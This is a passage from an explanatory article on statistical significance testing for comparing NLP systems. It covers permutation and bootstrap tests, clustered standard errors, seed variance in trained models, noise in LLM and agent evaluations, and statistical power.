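4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times and count k, the number of times that |δ*| ≥ |δ|.
5. Compute p = (k + 1) / (K + 1).

Adding 1 to both counts includes the original arrangement and prevents a p-value of zero. A one-sided test counts only differences of at least δ in A's favor. If the researcher swaps single words instead of sentences and the score is accuracy, only the words that exactly one system gets right affect the difference, and each swap is equally likely to favor either system. The permutation test is then the same as the exact version of McNemar's test.

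Yeh used this approach on the modifier example, but shuffled individual relations instead of sentences. The test set contained 103 modifier relations, and the first method had an F1 of 47.5 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the second. Yeh shuffled the 86 relations, correct or not, that only one of the methods had proposed. In 14,794 of 1,048,576 random shuffles, the first method led by at least the observed F1 gap, for a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The second method's lead in precision had a p-value of 0.025. The first method was significantly better on F1 and the second on precision, so the better method depends on the score.

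By 2006, parsing researchers could test a difference without writing their own program. That year, on the ÚFAL wiki, Dan Zeman recommended Dan Bikel's Comparator, a script for comparing two parsers.

### An exact permutation test for F1

Random sampling adds its own error. With 5,000 shuffles, an estimated p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of 0.003, so a borderline result can change between runs of the test. Trying every arrangement would remove this error, but N sentences have 2^N arrangements, far too many for a normal test set. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, avoid listing them all by using the fact that many arrangements give the same total.

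Their method is easiest to follow when the metric is accuracy. For each sentence, let d be the number of words that A got right minus the number that B got right. Swapping the outputs changes d to −d. The algorithm keeps a table of the possible running totals and their probabilities, starting with a total of 0 at probability 1. For each sentence, it moves half of each total's probability to the total plus d and the other half to the total minus d.

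Suppose three sentences have differences of 2, 1 and −1, so A leads by 2 words overall. After the first sentence, the total is −2 or 2, each with probability 1/2. After the second, it is −3, −1, 1 or 3, each with probability 1/4. After the third, the probabilities are as follows.

| Total | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The one-sided p-value is the probability of a total of at least 2, which is 3/8. The three sentences here have eight arrangements but only five totals. The advantage of working with totals grows quickly, because each new sentence doubles the number of arrangements but adds only a limited number of totals.

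Zmigrod and colleagues speed up the method further by using the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, to combine probability tables. For N sentences of at most G words each, the running time grows in proportion to GN · log(GN) · log N. On simulated part-of-speech tagging results for 10,000 sentences, the exact test took about a tenth of a second. It was ten times faster than sampling 20,000 arrangements and three times faster than sampling 5,000.

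F1 needs more bookkeeping because it is a ratio. It can be written as

F1 = T / (T + E/2)

where T is the number of correct brackets and E is the number of errors, counting both wrong and missing brackets. The parse of the Houston sentence had seven correct brackets and one error, which gives 7/7.5, or 93.3 percent as before. The difference between two parsers' F1 scores depends on four totals, T and E for each parser. The exact algorithm therefore tracks the joint probabilities of all four, computes the F1 difference for every combination, and adds up the probabilities of those at least as large as the observed difference.

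This removes the sampling error for F1 but does not save time on a large test set, because the running time now grows with the fourth power of GN. For the 2,416 sentences of section 23, with at most 40 brackets each, (GN)⁴ is about 9 × 10¹⁹. Zmigrod and colleagues timed only the accuracy version. Swapping never changes the two parsers' combined totals, so A's totals determine B's. Tracking only A's totals would reduce the fourth power to the second, but the table would still need about nine billion entries. Sampling remains the practical choice for F1 on a full test set, and with a million shuffles the standard error of a p-value near 0.05 is only about 0.0002.

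### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap treats the existing test set as a stand-in for the population to estimate how much the difference between two systems would vary across new test sets. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the following version.

1. Compute the observed difference δ in A's favor.
2. Draw N sentences at random, with replacement, from the N test sentences. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
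3. Compute the difference δ* between the parsers on the drawn sentences, using the same draw for both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. The one-sided p-value is the share of draws in which δ* > 2δ.

The factor of 2 in the last step comes from the null hypothesis, under which the values of δ* should cluster around zero. They cluster around δ instead because A leads by δ on the original test set, so the test subtracts δ from each value. A shifted value is larger than the observed difference when δ* − δ > δ, or δ* > 2δ. Without the shift, counting how often δ* > δ would give a p-value of about one half for any two parsers. For a two-sided test, the condition is |δ* − δ| ≥ |δ|.

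If the values of δ* are symmetric around δ, the p-value also equals the share of draws in which B beats A, as ÚFAL explains in its reading notes on the method. This makes the result easy to interpret for large test sets. The computation is fast because the program does not have to rescore any trees. For F1, it stores three counts per sentence (reference, proposed and correct brackets) and adds them up for each draw. O'Connor recommends 10,000 to 100,000 draws, which also give a confidence interval for the difference.

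### Choosing a test for a score

When the score is plain accuracy, McNemar's test and the bootstrap usually agree. Evert (2014) wrote in *Calculating statistical significant*, a message to a mailing list for corpus linguists, that McNemar's test gives the same answer as a correct bootstrap with much less computation. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) used both to compare four pairs of classifiers on 546 patient descriptions. The conclusions matched for three pairs and differed for the fourth because only the McNemar results were corrected for multiple tests.

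*Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) lists suitable tests for each score, and the table gives a selection. Parametric tests assume the data follow a particular distribution, here the normal distribution, and have more statistical power when that assumption holds.

| Score | Typical task | Parametric test | Non-parametric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAS and LAS, by sentence | Dependency parsing | t-test | Bootstrap or permutation |
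| Bracket recall | Constituency parsing | t-test | Bootstrap or permutation |
| Precision and F1 | Parsing | None | Bootstrap or permutation |
| Exact match | Question answering | t-test | Bootstrap or permutation |
| BLEU | Machine translation | None | Bootstrap or permutation |
| Counts of right and wrong answers | Sentiment classification | None | McNemar's test |
| Perplexity | Language modeling | None | Wilcoxon test |

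BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The t-tests should be paired whenever both systems ran on the same data. The bootstrap also requires a test set large and varied enough to represent the population.

A parametric test may still be possible where the entry is "None". Berg-Kirkpatrick has pointed out that BLEU is approximately normal on large test sets, apart from one irregularity in its length penalty, so a parametric test may be adequate there. F1 is also a smooth function of totals, so the same argument should apply to it. But resampling takes so little computation that parsing researchers have little reason to derive a formula.

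### Words, sentences and documents

All of these tests assume that the test items are independent. A word-level test therefore counts the two errors in the Houston example as separate evidence, although both came from one misreading. Yeh left this problem for later work but illustrated it with coin flips. Five independent flips of a fair coin all land on a chosen side once in 32 tries on average, but more often if each result makes the same result more likely on the next flip. This kind of dependence makes extreme results more common without changing the expected score.

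Researchers still use word-level tests. Choi and colleagues counted words, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, applied McNemar's test word by word to lemmatization (finding each word's dictionary form). Assuming that errors are independent is probably less harmful in lemmatization than in parsing, where one wrong attachment can force others.

A significance test can account for dependent observations by using units large enough to keep them together. A permutation test can swap the two systems' outputs for whole sentences or documents. A bootstrap can draw whole documents with replacement, which statisticians call a block bootstrap.

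Clustered standard errors achieve the same thing with a formula. Let d be the difference in score on one item, 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. For n items in clusters c, with an average difference d̄, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

where i and j both run over all the items in a cluster. If items in a cluster tend to favor the same system, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products of different items cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error.

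The adjustment can be large. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for single scores rather than differences, and for questions rather than words, so they don't transfer directly to parsing.

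Still, a small adjustment would be enough to change the result in the first worked example. With 1,000 disputed words, z was 2.21, so a standard error 13 percent larger would bring it below 1.96. To see how this could happen, let D be A's net lead in a cluster, that is, the words only A got right minus the words only B got right. When the overall difference is as small as 0.14 points, the formula reduces to approximately

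z = ΣD / √(ΣD²)

This is also the normal approximation to a permutation test that swaps whole clusters, and if each word is its own cluster, it is McNemar's z. The next table shows three analyses of the same 70-word lead. The 1,000 disputed words are assumed to lie in 650 sentences from 100 articles, with the same parser right on every disputed word in a sentence.

| Unit | Net lead per unit, for either parser | ΣD² | z | Two-sided p |
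|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 word in 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 2.21 | 0.03 |
| Sentence | 1 word in 400 sentences, 2 in 150, 3 in 100 | 1,900 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| Article | 5 words in each of 100 articles | 2,500 | 1.40 | 0.16 |

The numbers are invented, and in real data the effect can go the other way. If A alone is right on one word in a sentence and B alone is right on another, the two differences cancel in D, and the word-level test is too conservative.

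The sentence is the smallest reasonable unit for parsing, because a parser builds one tree at a time and each decision affects the rest of that tree. Documents are safer if the claim is about new articles. A word that appears once in an article is likely to appear again, so a parser that mishandles it may repeat the error. But a test set contains far fewer documents than sentences. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal approximation work for benchmarks with thousands of examples but are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred. A clustered standard error computed from a few dozen articles has a similar weakness.

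### How large a gain is usually significant

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, asked whether each task has a typical gain above which a difference will be significant. They ran the paired bootstrap on a very large number of system pairs in five tasks to check rules of thumb such as the one parsing researchers used, a gain of about 0.4 points of F1.

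For three tasks, they used outputs that research groups had submitted to public competitions: 58 summarization systems, 21 dependency parsers and 31 machine translation systems. For constituency parsing and word alignment, which matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation, they retrained existing systems on random resamples of the training data to generate their own. They then took all pairs of systems with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06 and set the threshold for each task at the gain that 95 percent of those pairs did not exceed. ÚFAL lists separate thresholds for similar and dissimilar systems in four of the tasks.

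| Task and score | Test set | Similar systems | Dissimilar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing, UAS | 690 Chinese sentences | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Constituency parsing, F1 | Section 23 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Machine translation, BLEU | 2,034 German sentences | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Word alignment, error rate | 100 sentences | 0.50 | 1.12 |

For summarization, the threshold was 1.10 points of ROUGE, which measures a summary's overlap with one written by a person. The test set had only 48 groups of documents.

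Similar systems need a smaller gain to reach significance because they make many of the same mistakes. In Yeh's terms, their scores are highly correlated, which reduces the standard error of the difference. For the same reason, b + c is small in McNemar's test. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that in the competition data, two systems from the same research group tended to reach significance with a smaller gap than systems from different groups.

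Test set size also affected the threshold, which was lower for larger sets. The kind of text had little effect when the size stayed the same. A threshold is therefore useful only for the test set it came from.

O'Connor criticized the study in a blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, arguing that its graphs of gain against significance showed a basic statistical fact that was already known. For a score that is a simple average, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of the per-item differences divided by √n. The gain needed for significance therefore depends on the systems, the task and the size of the test set, so no single gain can imply significance for a whole task. Berg-Kirkpatrick replied in the comments that each pair of systems has its own standard deviation, so the points on the graphs did not have to fall near a common curve. The points did fall near one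 because, at p-values near 0.05, differences between pairs mattered less than the size of the test set. The reply supports using a threshold to judge old papers whose outputs are no longer available. When the outputs exist, the formula or a resampling test can assess significance directly.

The threshold of 0.47 for section 23 is probably too high for current parsers. The best parser on the ACL's list scored 92.1, and the leading ones now score about 96.4, so they make less than half as many errors. If the number of disagreements fell in the same proportion, the threshold for similar parsers would be about 0.32. This is a rough extrapolation, and smaller gains can still be significant because the threshold marks the upper end of the borderline cases. But the 0.02-point gap between the top two parsers on NLP-progress would be significant only if their outputs were almost identical.

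### When the text changes

The earlier comparison of results on section 23 with those on other newspaper sections and the Brown corpus covered only p-values near 0.05. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues repeated it for smaller p-values. The table shows how often the system that scored higher on section 23 also scored higher on the other text.

| p-value on section 23 | Section 22 | Section 24 | Brown |
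|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 to 0.0025 | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| 0.0025 to 0.005 | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 56% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 88% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | 83% | 74% | 48% |

When one parser beat another on section 23 with a p-value below 0.01, it also did better on the other two newspaper sections at least 85 percent of the time. On Brown, it did better only 73 percent of the time, even with the smallest p-values in the table. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that a p-value on section 23 must be below 0.00125 to predict performance on Brown reasonably well.

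That figure should not become a general rule for new kinds of text, because it comes from one pair of corpora and one set of parsers, many of which were retrained versions of the same programs. Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) also found, in *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, that significance results were very sensitive to sample size and to properties such as sentence length, which vary between corpora.

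In a blog post, O'Connor objected to predicting performance on Brown from a p-value at all. Even a tiny gap can have a very small p-value if the two parsers are nearly identical. O'Connor suggested plotting the parsers' scores on Brown against their scores on the *Journal* text, with error bars. A researcher with annotated sentences from the new source can run the paired test on them.

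## Separating a method from a lucky training run

A paired test compares two sets of trained weights, so its p-value does not show how either parser would score if it were retrained with another random seed. When the claim is about methods, each training run is one observation.

### Two name taggers retrained 127 times

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, measured how much the seed alone can change a result. They reran two neural systems for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations in text, and changed only the seed. Ma and Hovy, who built one of the systems, had reported a higher F1 on English data from the CoNLL 2003 competition than Lample and colleagues had for the other, and had concluded that their own system was significantly better.

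| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The order of the two systems reversed, with Lample's having the higher median and varying less. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. The best and worst of those runs were 1.01 points apart, nearly four times the published gap between the two systems. The difference between those two runs was significant at p < 0.0001, even after correcting for the number of seeds.

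Reimers and Gurevych drew 1,830 network configurations across five tagging tasks and trained each one twice with different random seeds. On the CoNLL named-entity task, the median difference between the two runs was 0.38 F1 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. The largest difference was on a dataset of entity mentions, where one seed gave an F1 of 82.5 and the other 74.3.

Parser scores may vary less between training runs, but the leading parsers' scores are also closer together. The stack-pointer parser's lead in UAS over the rebuilt biaffine parser was smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs.

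### An architecture tested against itself

A year later, Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often random seeds alone make one approach appear better than another. They trained one tagging network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, assigned half of the models to "approach A" and half to "approach Ã", and compared pairs using the paired bootstrap at a threshold of 0.05. Since the approaches were identical, a valid test of approaches should find a significant difference in about 5 percent of pairs.

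One comparison used single runs of each approach. The other imitated common practice by taking 50 runs of each approach and comparing only the run of each with the best development score.

| Task | Single runs, significant | Best of 50 on development data, significant | Correlation of development and test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 0.15 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 0.24 |
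| Phrase chunking (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 0.26 |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 0.23 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 0.42 |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 0.33 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | −0.02 |

Many of these trained models really did differ in quality, so the bootstrap results were not wrong. The error is to conclude from them that one approach is better than the other.

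### Why the best development score is not a cure

Choosing by development score discards the failed runs, which is why the rates in the middle column are lower than those in the column before it. But it does not bring the rate near 5 percent, and more runs hardly help. On English names, the rate was still 21 percent when Reimers and Gurevych chose from 100 runs instead of 50.

The reason is that a development score is also a noisy measurement:

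development score = true score + development noise

test score = true score + test noise

In their example, one run has a true score of 80 but loses 2 points to bad luck on the development set, while another has a true score of 76 but gains 2 points from good luck. Both score 78, so the developers have no grounds for preferring either. On the test set, the runs might score 81 and 75. If a rival approach scores 79, the choice of run decides which approach appears to win.

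The run of Lample's tagger with the best development score, 94.44, scored 90.31 on the test set. The run with the second-best development score, 94.28, scored 91.00 on the test set, and the difference between the two test scores was significant (p < 0.002).

A larger development set would reduce the noise in the choice, and Reimers and Gurevych recommend making it about as large as the test set. Even a perfect choice would describe only the top of each system's range, though, and a team that can afford more runs gets a higher top. (Reporting the best seed also introduces a bias of its own.)

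### Five seeds per parser

The developers can instead keep all the runs. They tune both parsers with comparable effort, fix the settings, train each parser several times with different seeds, and score every run on the same test set. They then report each parser's mean score, standard deviation and number of runs. Here are invented UAS scores for five runs of each parser.

| Seed | Parser A | Parser B |
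|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.78 | 95.88 |
| 2 | 96.06 | 95.90 |
| 3 | 95.70 | 95.96 |
| 4 | 95.82 | 95.84 |
| 5 | 95.74 | 95.92 |
| Mean | 95.82 | 95.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.04 |

A's best run beats B's best by 0.10 points, or 50 words on a test set of 50,000. If exactly one of the two trained parsers is right on 600 of those words, McNemar's test gives z = 50/√600 = 2.04 and a p-value of 0.04. Someone who wants to install a parser should take A's second run. But B has the higher mean, so a new run of B would probably beat a new run of A.

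Two standard tests can check whether B's lead could be luck with seeds. Welch's t-test compares the means:

t = (mean of B − mean of A) / √( s_A²/n + s_B²/m )

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations and n and m the numbers of runs. Here t = 0.08/0.066 = 1.21, with a two-sided p-value of 0.28. The test assumes that scores are roughly normal, which A's one high run makes doubtful.

The rank-sum test, or Mann-Whitney test, needs no such assumption. It compares every run of B with every run of A and counts the wins. B wins 20 of the 25 comparisons, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.15. With five runs each, the p-value cannot be any smaller if A's best run scores above all of B's. B looks better, but five seeds are too few to be sure.

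The rank-sum test needs at least four runs of each parser to reach 0.05. With three runs each, p is 0.10 even if every run of one parser beats every run of the other. When the runs come in matched pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can replace it and needs at least six pairs, the number that Reimers and Gurevych propose for competitions. These minimums suffice only if nearly every run of one parser beats the other's. To show how many runs realistic gaps require, Reimers and Gurevych compared average scores from different sets of runs of the same network. The table gives the difference in F1 that only 5 percent of these comparisons exceeded.

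| Task | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase chunking | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| English names | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 4.32 | 2.41 | 1.93 | 1.39 | 0.97 |

Testing Ma and Hovy's published lead of 0.27 points would thus have required about ten runs of each system. When Reimers and Gurevych compared sets of 25 runs from identical approaches, the Welch and Wilcoxon tests both gave false positives about 5 percent of the time on all seven tasks, as expected.

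However, these tests treat the test sentences as fixed. With enough seeds, they can show that B's method does better on section 23, but not that it would do better on other newspaper text. That requires a test over sentences as well, or new splits of the data.

### Almost stochastic order

An unstable method that occasionally fails can still have a high mean score. In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) therefore proposed comparing whole score distributions. One distribution is stochastically larger than another if its score is at least as high at every rank, from the worst run to the best. Neural systems rarely meet this condition, so the test measures how badly they violate it.

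1. Sort each parser's scores from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank.
2. Square the gap at each rank.
3. Divide the sum of squares at the ranks where B is behind by the sum over all ranks. The result is the violation ratio ε. At 0, B is ahead everywhere, and at 1, A is.
4. Resample the runs of each parser with replacement many times, recompute ε each time, and find the standard deviation of the results.
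5. Add a safety margin to get an upper bound, ε_min. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.645 times that standard deviation.
6. Declare B better if ε_min is below a limit chosen in advance.

In the five-seed example, B leads by 0.14, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 points at the first four ranks and trails by 0.10 at the top. The violation ratio is 0.0100/0.0736 = 0.14. (With unequal numbers of runs, the test compares quantiles instead of ranks, and integrals replace the sums.)

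Dror and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 and applied the test to 510 comparisons from Reimers and Gurevych's experiments, which varied both seeds and hyperparameters. The test identified a winner in every comparison, compared with 1 percent for the Mann-Whitney test and 49 percent for a rule that required both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation.

Always naming a winner can be a flaw, since some pairs of systems may be equally good. Dror and colleagues also compared each of 255 sets of scores with a copy that had slight random noise added. The middle 95 percent of the ε values ran from 0.40 to 0.63, so a limit of 0.5 would have produced many false winners. They suggest 0.4 for such cases. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), whose software package *deep-significance* includes the test, recommend 0.2 after simulations with several kinds of score distribution. In those simulations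 the test produced fewer false positives than the usual tests but missed more real differences.

The limit matters in the example, where the resampled values of ε would need a standard deviation under 0.04 to get ε_min below 0.2. They vary far more than that because a third of the resamples leave out A's one high run, which drops ε to zero. Dror and colleagues give no minimum number of runs, and the comparisons they discuss in detail use between 41 and 3,898 runs per system.

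Squaring the gaps also gives great weight to rare runs that fail badly. In one comparison, taggers trained with variational dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a mean F1 of 88.50, against 87.72 without dropout. Training without dropout still came out ahead in the test, with ε = 0.03, probably because a few of the dropout runs collapsed, one to an F1 of 1.2. A developer who can spot a collapsed run and restart it would reasonably choose dropout.

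### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use the probability that one run of method A scores higher than one run of method B, which is easier to interpret. They call an advantage meaningful if this probability reaches 0.75.

1. Train A and B in pairs, with the same data split and the same seeds within each pair.
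2. Compute the share of pairs that A wins.
3. Redraw the pairs with replacement many times and recompute the share, to get a 95 percent confidence interval.
4. If the lower end of the interval is 0.5 or less, draw no conclusion.
5. If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, conclude that A is better.

If the seeds in the example define the pairs, B wins four of five. The interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so the procedure gives no conclusion. The number of runs needed of each system is

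N ≥ ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 (γ − 0.5)) )²

where γ is the probability to be detected and the two values of 1.645 set the rates of false positives and false negatives at 5 percent. For γ = 0.75 this gives 29 runs. For 0.6 it gives about 180, and for 0.55 over 700.

The last step is lenient because it requires only that the data not rule out a probability of 0.75. With 29 pairs, 20 wins (a share of 0.69) are enough. A "meaningful" gain can also be small. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same variance, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in mean score of about 0.95 standard deviations. For a parser whose scores vary as little as the stack-pointer parser's, that is 0.04 points of UAS, or 23 words in section 23.

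In simulations with 50 runs per system, the procedure had a false-claim rate of about 5 percent and missed about 30 percent of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs using a threshold based on the size of typical published gains gave a false-claim rate of about 10 percent and missed 75 percent of meaningful improvements. Applying the same threshold to averages kept the false-claim rate under 5 percent but missed 90 percent of meaningful improvements.

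### Which sources of randomness to vary

Researchers most often vary the seed for the initial weights, but this is not the most important source of randomness. Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks, two of which involved fine-tuning the language model BERT. They varied one source of randomness at a time, training 200 times for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or repeating the search for hyperparameters.

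Runs that share a fixed choice also share its luck, and averaging cannot remove what they share. If v is the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average of k runs is

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

As k grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρv. With ρ = 0.5, the average of a thousand runs has about the same variance as the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found ρ to be about 0.5 when they varied only the initial weights, on the task where doing so helped most. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, the average of 100 runs was as precise as the average of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. These runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the hyperparameter search for every run.

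To separate a parsing method from a lucky training run, researchers need to vary the initial weights, the order of the sentences, dropout and, where possible, the data split. A paper may need to report results from several seeds on the standard split, for comparison with published scores, and results from a set of random splits.

### Fixed models with varying answers

Bouthillier and colleagues excluded models that researchers can use but not retrain, such as those sold through an online interface, because only the test data could then vary. Large language models have added another source of variation. They usually choose each word at random from weighted candidates, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

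Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources. Prediction noise comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having drawn these questions and not others. For N questions with K answers to each, the standard error of the score is

SE = √( (V_data + V_pred/K) / N )

where V_data is the variance between questions in the model's expected score and V_pred is the average variance between answers to one question. More answers per question reduce only the second term. The same formula applies to the difference between two models, with variances of the difference. Pairing then shrinks the data term.

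Wang illustrates the effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

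Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise was usually less than half of prediction noise. It was about one sixth on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, but that figure comes from two training runs that started from the same model, which makes them unusually similar. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 shifted the dominant source from prediction noise to data noise but left the total about the same.

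Averaging a model's scores over many answers measures how often a single answer is right, which can differ from how often a majority vote is right. If one model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90 percent chance, their average scores differ by about 30 points, but a majority vote over many answers would get nearly every question right with either model.

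Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise for agents, which work through a task in many steps. They ran three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each, on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 31.4 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 and a range of 28.8 to 32.4.

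Temperature 0, which should always select the most likely word, did not remove the variation. One agent's score still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. Small rounding differences can change one word, which then changes everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Because the tasks stayed the same, these spreads contain no data noise. By Wang's formula, a single run at 31.4 percent on 500 tasks has a total standard error of 2.1 points. The run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 accounts for less than a quarter of that variance, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks. In a paired comparison of two similar agents, much of the task noise cancels, but the run noise of both agents remains. Two such agents with one run each would need to differ by about 2.8 points to rule out run noise as the only cause. According to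 *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

Other measurements from 2026 show where the noise arises:

- *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, and the other 16 varied.
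- *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates the agent from the language model that grades it. For GPT-5.4, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three complete runs and 0.95 points over three gradings of identical transcripts.
- *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, gives average standard deviations of 0.2 points or less on its large benchmarks and up to 4.2 points on one with 100 questions.

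Many of these figures rest on three runs, which is very few for estimating a spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate. Three runs can still show that a ranking is meaningless. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a web programming benchmark, the grades of the Anthropic models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between runs.

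To support a claim about a training method, researchers need to repeat the training, not just collect more answers from the same model. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, as Reimers and Gurevych had found with taggers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, fewer did.

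## How small a difference a test set can detect

When a significance test finds no significant difference between two systems, either they are about equally good or the test set is too small to tell them apart. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test set can detect with that power.

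### Power for paired data

Suppose two systems answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share q of those questions. If the true difference in accuracy is δ, the standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √( (q − δ²) / n )

For significance at the two-sided 0.05 level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would produce a smaller observed one half the time, so its power is only 50 percent. Reaching 80 percent takes another 0.84 standard errors. Since δ² is usually tiny compared with q, the minimum detectable difference is about

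δ_min ≈ 2.8 √( q / n )

and the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ is about 7.85 q/δ². *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a general version for scores of any kind. The table applies the formula to a benchmark of 400 questions and to the 2,416 sentences of section 23, where an item counts as right if the whole parse is correct.

| Share of items that exactly one system gets right | 400 questions (points) | 2,416 sentences (points) |
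|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 3.1 |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many items. With 10 percent disagreement, a 1-point difference needs about 7,850 questions.

For UAS, the items are the 57,000 words of section 23. If exactly one of the two parsers is right on 2 percent of these words, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.17 points. This is too small because errors within a sentence are correlated. In the earlier example with 1,000 disputed words, the sentence-level standard error was 37 percent larger than the word-level one. The same adjustment here would give 0.23 points.

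Someone planning a comparison can estimate q by running both systems on development data. If that isn't possible, they can use Wang's finding that on many language model benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. By this rule, q is about 9 percent for two similar models at 90 percent accuracy and 25 percent for two at 50 percent. On 400 questions, the detectable differences would be 4.2 and 7.0 points.

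If a model's answers to the same question vary, collecting several answers per question also lets a test set detect smaller differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a hypothetical example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

According to *evalci*, a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. On 2,500 items, that gap would be significant in a paired test unless the models disagreed on more than about 26 percent of the items, so the warning mostly applies to people who have only the two scores and can't run a paired test.

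These figures assume a correct standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The smallest detectable difference would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the calculated one.

### Benchmarks too small for the gains claimed on them

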